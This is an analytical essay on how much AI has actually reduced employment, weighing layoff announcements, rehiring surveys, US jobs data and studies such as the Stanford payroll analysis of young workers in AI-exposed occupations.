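An estimate of future job losses at IBM seems to have later been reported as layoffs. In May 2023 chief executive Arvind Krishna said that AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, or roughly 7,800. Part of the reduction was to come from not replacing people who left. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that IBM cut 8,000 workers and then rehired some because its software couldn't do tasks that required empathy or judgement. The 8,000 is so close to Krishna's estimate that it is probably the same number, rounded up.

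Krishna's account two years later was much more modest. He said AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and IBM's total employment had risen because it was hiring programmers and salespeople. Because IBM sells AI, he had an interest in showing that the company also creates jobs. But total employment can rise while one department loses jobs, as at SAP, and a dismissed human resources worker could seldom take one of the new jobs.

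A job can also continue under another employer. Information Age's *AI layoffs could lead to hiring boom* (2026) reports that the Australian airline Qantas announced in November 2026 that it would cut 850 jobs over the coming years and move back-office work to India through the consulting firm Accenture, with more use of AI and automation. Qantas will have 850 fewer jobs if it keeps to the plan, but Accenture will need people for the work the software can't do. AI and automation will have removed only the difference between the 850 jobs and the number Accenture needs, and people outside the companies are unlikely to learn that figure.

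National Australia Bank intends to cut up to 2,500 jobs in Australia by mid-2027 and to rely less on consultants, according to International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026). If consulting firms then need fewer people, those losses would be on top of the 2,500.

### How often companies rehire

Surveys suggest rehiring after AI-linked cuts is common, though they disagree about how common. Robert Half, an international recruitment firm, found that just under a third of American and Canadian hiring managers who had removed a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. The most common reason was that AI needed more human checking than they had expected. In Canada the share was 34%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. On its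 website, Robert Half shortens the finding to "3 in 10 employers", which readers could easily mistake for a share of all employers.

A February 2026 survey by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, gives much higher numbers. It covered 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that, among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 35.6% had already refilled more than half of the roles and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. If every organisation counts equally, these figures put the average share of roles refilled between 26% and 60%.

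Personnel records show a far lower figure. Visier, which analyses such records for employers, found that 5.3% of dismissed employees were hired back, according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*. This figure covers people, while the surveys cover roles, which a company can fill with someone new, perhaps at lower pay. It also includes cuts not linked to AI. Returning roles therefore create openings for job seekers, but Visier's records suggest they seldom go to the people who lost them.

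Managers also regret layoffs more often than they reverse them. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders in 2025. It found that 39% had cut jobs because of AI and that 55% of those, or about one in five of all the leaders surveyed, thought it had been the wrong decision. Orgvue also calculates that companies spend $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs, once they include costs such as severance, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). That ratio means little without a time period, because a company pays severance once but saves the wages every year. Robert Half, Careerminds and Orgvue all sell services to companies changing their workforces, so each has some interest in showing that employers get layoffs wrong.

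The most quoted numbers on rehiring are forecasts. In February 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In its survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% said they had made such cuts, so the forecast implies rehiring at roughly one company in ten. A month later The Washington Times (2026) extended the forecast to all companies that had cut jobs for AI-related reasons. In September Gartner (2026) predicted more broadly that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them would need to be rehired by 2029. By November Information Age was reporting this prediction as something Gartner had "found".

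Both forecasts could turn out too high. Gartner based the first on the view that AI wasn't mature enough to replace human agents, and AI has improved a great deal since then. A company that cut jobs too early in 2025 may find, before it rehires anyone, that newer software can do the work.

No published study appears to have tracked a sample of AI-linked announcements to see what happened, so the share of announced cuts that companies carry out is unknown. The Washington Times notes that the United States has no reliable count even of workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later got them back. It is also too early to judge many of the plans, because HP, Standard Chartered and Mizuho are spreading their cuts over several years and HSBC was only considering cuts. These four plans make up nearly two fifths of the jobs in Reuters' October table.

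## What employment data show about AI and jobs

The 100,000 potential job cuts that Reuters counted are few relative to the size of the labour market. American employers laid off or dismissed 1.567 million people in October 2026, or about 50,000 a day, according to official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) figures cited in *Job Market* (Carter, 2026). Reuters' worldwide tally, which covers plans for several years ahead, therefore equals about two days of ordinary layoffs and dismissals in one country. If all 100,000 cuts fell in the United States and were spread evenly over three years, they would add fewer than 3,000 to a typical month, or about 0.2%. The tally covers fewer than one in 30,000 of the more than three billion people who have work worldwide.

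National statistics would therefore hardly change if every company carried out its planned cuts. AI could still be having a much larger effect that companies don't announce, because employment also depends on hiring. American employers hired 5.4 million people in October, while 5.2 million left or lost their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Layoffs and dismissals made up about 30% of the departures, and most of the rest were resignations. A 1% drop in hiring would mean 54,000 fewer hires a month, which would exceed Reuters' entire count within two months.

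### The jobs report for November 2026

US employment fell by 6,000 in November, although analysts had expected it to grow by about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000 and September's from 60,000 to 3,000, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows. These two corrections total 78,000 jobs, so routine revisions could easily obscure an effect as large as Reuters' tally.

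The unemployment rate nevertheless fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 and people who aren't looking for a job don't count as unemployed. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people. But CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) described the report as a sign that employers may be holding back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. Neither explanation involves AI.

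The job losses by sector don't suggest that AI was the cause either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, and AI can do little of the work in a kitchen or a hotel laundry. Transport and warehousing lost 13,000, some of them perhaps to older kinds of automation, and government lost 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, and Rainey says massive investment in AI helped the sector.

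The average over the year is a better guide than one month's figure. Employers added 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Including November and the latest revisions lowers the 2026 average to about 70,000, still far above 2025's. Job growth picked up in the same year that AI systems became much more capable and employers blamed AI for many more cuts. That would be hard to explain if AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, unless the boom in AI investment was creating enough jobs to offset the losses.

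Employers were also advertising more of the jobs that seem most at risk from AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that between September and October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The layoff rate stayed at 1% of employment, close to its lowest level on record. But the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, so the extra openings had not yet led to extra hiring.

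### What Goldman Sachs's estimate implies

Figures for the whole economy can hide losses in particular occupations, so most research on AI and employment compares occupations by their AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is high for bookkeepers and low for roofers. Workers in highly exposed occupations may lose their jobs to AI or get more done with it.

Goldman Sachs estimated that the US industries most exposed to AI lost a net 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, or 60,000 to 120,000 over the year. That is roughly the size of Reuters' tally, but for only one country and one year. Without those losses, US job growth would have been between 14,700 and 19,700 a month instead of 9,700. Growth at either rate would still have been very weak, so AI was not the main cause of the weakness, even if Goldman is right. ABC News blames high interest rates and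 uncertainty about President Trump's trade policies.

The estimate depends on a judgement about how many people those industries would have employed without AI, which nobody can observe. It also leaves out jobs that AI creates elsewhere, such as building data centres.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measured how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

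The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the group most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The table below applies these percentages to 1,000 young workers. In November 2022, about 57% of the young people in the sample worked in the two most exposed groups.

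| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Three less exposed groups | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The economists' main figure is a 19% shortfall in young workers in exposed occupations, the difference between 507 and 627. These occupations started with 570 young workers and lost 63, which left 507. They would have had 627 if they had grown as less exposed occupations did. The shortfall is therefore larger than the actual fall in employment in these occupations, though readers can easily confuse the two. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%.

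The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation that also accounted for firm-wide changes. Comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate how fast the shortfall is growing.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in less exposed occupations. If companies had been dismissing them to make room for AI, departures should have risen. Layoffs may still matter in some places. The study cites research from California that found some signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees.

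How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them (automation) or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to compare occupations. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less when the share of automating uses was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. With Anthropic's more recent data, the figure was about 8 points. The difference shrank with age and nearly vanished among workers over 40. In occupations where people mostly used Claude as a helper, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

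This is better evidence that AI is responsible than the 19% gap, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously follow the way people use a chatbot. However, the evidence relies on one company's data about its own product, Claude, whose users may not be typical.

One possible reason young workers suffer most is that AI has learned mainly from text. A new graduate's knowledge comes largely from textbooks and written procedures, which AI can reproduce. An experienced colleague also knows which client always pays late or when figures look wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. They call this evidence only suggestive.

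Pay has reacted much less than employment. The economists found that base salaries grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, which are often a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations.

The study's biggest weakness is its sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the American economy. It also follows only firms that stayed in business and kept using ADP. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The smaller figure is within the survey's margin of error, so there may have been no gap.

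In a summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists trace most of this discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They point out that government administrative records show a pattern broadly like their own. The comparison stops in 2024, before the gap reached its present size. But until newer national data confirm the 19% figure, it is safer to treat it as a finding about ADP's larger clients than about all young Americans.

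### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). That shortfall is fifteen times Reuters' worldwide tally. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

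They extended the earlier growth of white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual number, about 31.9 million, leaving a gap of about 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so a little under half of the gap consists of jobs that once existed. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the earlier growth had continued.

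The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Almost all of the 1.5 million would disappear if we assumed that white-collar employment would have grown just 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before. The 2005–2019 period is a reasonable choice because it covers both a deep recession and a long recovery, so it isn't unusually strong. But the American workforce shrank by 1 million over the past year, according to Rainey, and a country with fewer people available for work can't be expected to keep adding jobs at the old pace.

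A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment was falling. A general shortage should have limited hiring in other sectors too, although employers can be short of accountants even when there are too many waiters.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few companies had reorganised any work around it. Interest rates had been rising for a year, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers mention both as possible causes. AI may have become the main cause later, but a single gap measured at the end of the period can't show whether or when that happened.

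The report also found that in industries where many firms use AI, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. This fits the Stanford findings, and a general fall in hiring can't explain it because the measure is a share of postings. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that entry-level postings in New York fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024. That figure is less useful because 2022 was near the peak of the hiring boom, so much of the drop would probably have happened without AI.

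RAISE US exists to help workers train for an economy with AI, and two dozen large companies and philanthropies backed its launch, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It has an interest in the subject because a finding that AI is closing off office careers supports the case for its work.

### Studies that find little effect

If AI were shutting young people out of office jobs, more of this year's graduates should have been unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that provides the official unemployment rate. The study looked at June, July and August 2026 because graduates enter the labour market in summer and because 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect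 to appear.

The researchers found no jump in unemployment compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates also did no worse than before relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree, so a strong economy was probably not hiding any harm from AI. Counting people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the researchers still found no statistically significant increase in 2026.

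These results are stronger evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market than against a moderate effect. The survey includes relatively few recent graduates in any one month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided young workers by occupation. The unemployment rate also misses some kinds of harm. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. In the payroll data, the same person would be missing from an exposed occupation, so the findings of the two studies can both be correct.

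Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that several other research teams, including one at Yale led by Martha Gimbel, have found no widespread fall in employment in exposed occupations. That research dates from 2025, so it can't capture the effects of newer AI systems, but the Stanford data for all ages also show no widespread fall up to June 2026.

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,250 Americans in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion they connected with AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist and runs a consultancy on responsible AI, said the result surprised him.

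The country has about 160 million workers, so 3% would mean nearly 5 million lost jobs, more than twenty times the AI-attributed cuts that Challenger has counted since 2023. Some of the difference must come from small firms and unannounced dismissals that tallies miss. But workers often don't know why they lost a job, and someone who has read a lot about AI may blame it for an ordinary cost cut. Because so few people answered yes, the true share could also be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

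At October's rate, American employers would lay off or dismiss about 67 million people over the three and a half years the question covers, counting people more than once if they lost several jobs. Even 5 million job losses from AI would be only roughly 7% of that. Dixon's question also leaves out people who were never hired, the group that the Stanford and Burning Glass studies are about.

### Jobs that nobody fills

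A large effect on a small group can be hard to see in an average. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the 120 jobs missing per 1,000 young workers in the table above amount to fewer than 12 per 1,000 workers of all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 60 per 1,000 over the same period. The Stanford economists could therefore find a serious problem for young people in exposed jobs but no sign of one in total employment.

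A small cut in hiring is enough to reduce the number of young workers, even without layoffs. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, evenly spread across the four ages, and hires only 22-year-olds. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the age group, even if they stay with the company, so it must hire 25 more to keep the number at 100. If it hires 20 a year instead, it has 95 young workers after one year and 80 after four, without dismissing anyone. In this simple model, cutting yearly hiring by only about one eighth would produce the 11% fall in the Stanford data.

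A company that hires fewer people, like one that shrinks by attrition, has nothing to announce, so Reuters' tally would not include those lost jobs even if AI were the only reason for them. Applicants who get no reply can't report the loss either, because they can't know that a job would have existed without AI.

Job losses at small firms are just as hard to see. The 29 companies in Reuters' October table were planning to cut more than 3,000 jobs each on average. A dental practice that doesn't replace its receptionist because software now books the appointments would not appear in such a table. If 100,000 small firms each left one job unfilled, the effect would equal the whole tally. ADP's payroll sample has a similar gap because it contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. New businesses could also be hiring some of the young people that larger companies no longer hire. Americans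 have been applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, though early research suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people.

AI has made job advertisements harder to interpret as evidence of these missing jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them. Some of October's new openings in finance and business services may be of this kind.

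Official statistics also lag behind companies' decisions, because laid-off workers stay on the payroll until their notice ends, as many did at Meta, and plans such as P&G's take years to carry out. The Stanford data end in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's in August, both before the most capable AI systems now in use were released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have begun updating their main results monthly, which should shorten the wait for evidence on newer systems.

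Given a long lag, today's low unemployment does not prove that AI will do little harm, but the lag is not evidence of future harm either. A claim that the harm will come later can be tested only if it includes a date. If AI keeps spreading through offices and the gap for young workers is still around 19% in two years, the case for a large effect will be much weaker.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

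The gap for young workers could have causes other than AI, and the Stanford economists tested several. For example, they compared occupations that were similarly sensitive to interest rates and checked whether those more exposed to AI still did worse. If interest rates had caused the gap, it should shrink or disappear in this comparison. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

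| What the comparison takes into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before the gap started to open, so the timing fits. But high rates hurt construction most, and construction has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for sensitivity to rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office employers. Interest rates remain a much better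 explanation for the weak job growth of 2025, which affected the whole economy.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the decline in young people's employment, but mostly the decline before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed up to the middle of 2020, because office workers could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If companies had only been correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but the most exposed occupations lost another 17 or 18 points relative to the least exposed. The result is nearly the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms, which were among the heaviest recruiters during the pandemic.

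The study cites work by Frank and colleagues, who found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out. This suggests that exposed occupations had other problems, although AI could still have contributed to what happened afterwards.

The evidence on remote work is divided. New employees who rarely meet colleagues in person are harder to train, so companies with many people at home may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, the link hardly weakened, even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied that method as closely as they could. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Payroll records are a more reliable source for who has a job. But Fairlie and Wu found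 some evidence in official survey data that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, so remote work deserves more attention as an explanation than the table alone suggests.

Of the three factors, education makes by far the largest difference. When the economists accounted for how many workers in each occupation have a college degree, the gap fell by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other. With all three factors included, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

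Graduates may be struggling to find work for reasons unrelated to AI. A Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, summarised by the American education organisation All4Ed (2026), found that the gap between the unemployment rates of young college graduates and young people with only a high school education was the smallest since the late 1970s. The gap had narrowed mainly because graduates had been finding jobs less easily for decades, a trend that began before both the pandemic and AI. Pupils whose schools closed during the pandemic may also have entered the labour market less prepared.

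But allowing for education by comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates may also hide some of the damage done by AI. Generative AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so occupations with many graduates are exposed to it largely because of what graduates know. Such comparisons are also difficult to make, because no more than 35% of workers in the least exposed group of occupations have a degree.

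Among occupations where less than 30% of workers had a degree, young people's employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, such as office clerks and receptionists. A crisis among graduates can't explain this difference, which also extended to workers up to the age of 30. A few years of experience therefore seem to protect people without a degree less than they protect graduates.

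AI has therefore probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but the effect may be only half the 19% figure. It may be smaller still across the whole economy if the national surveys are more accurate.
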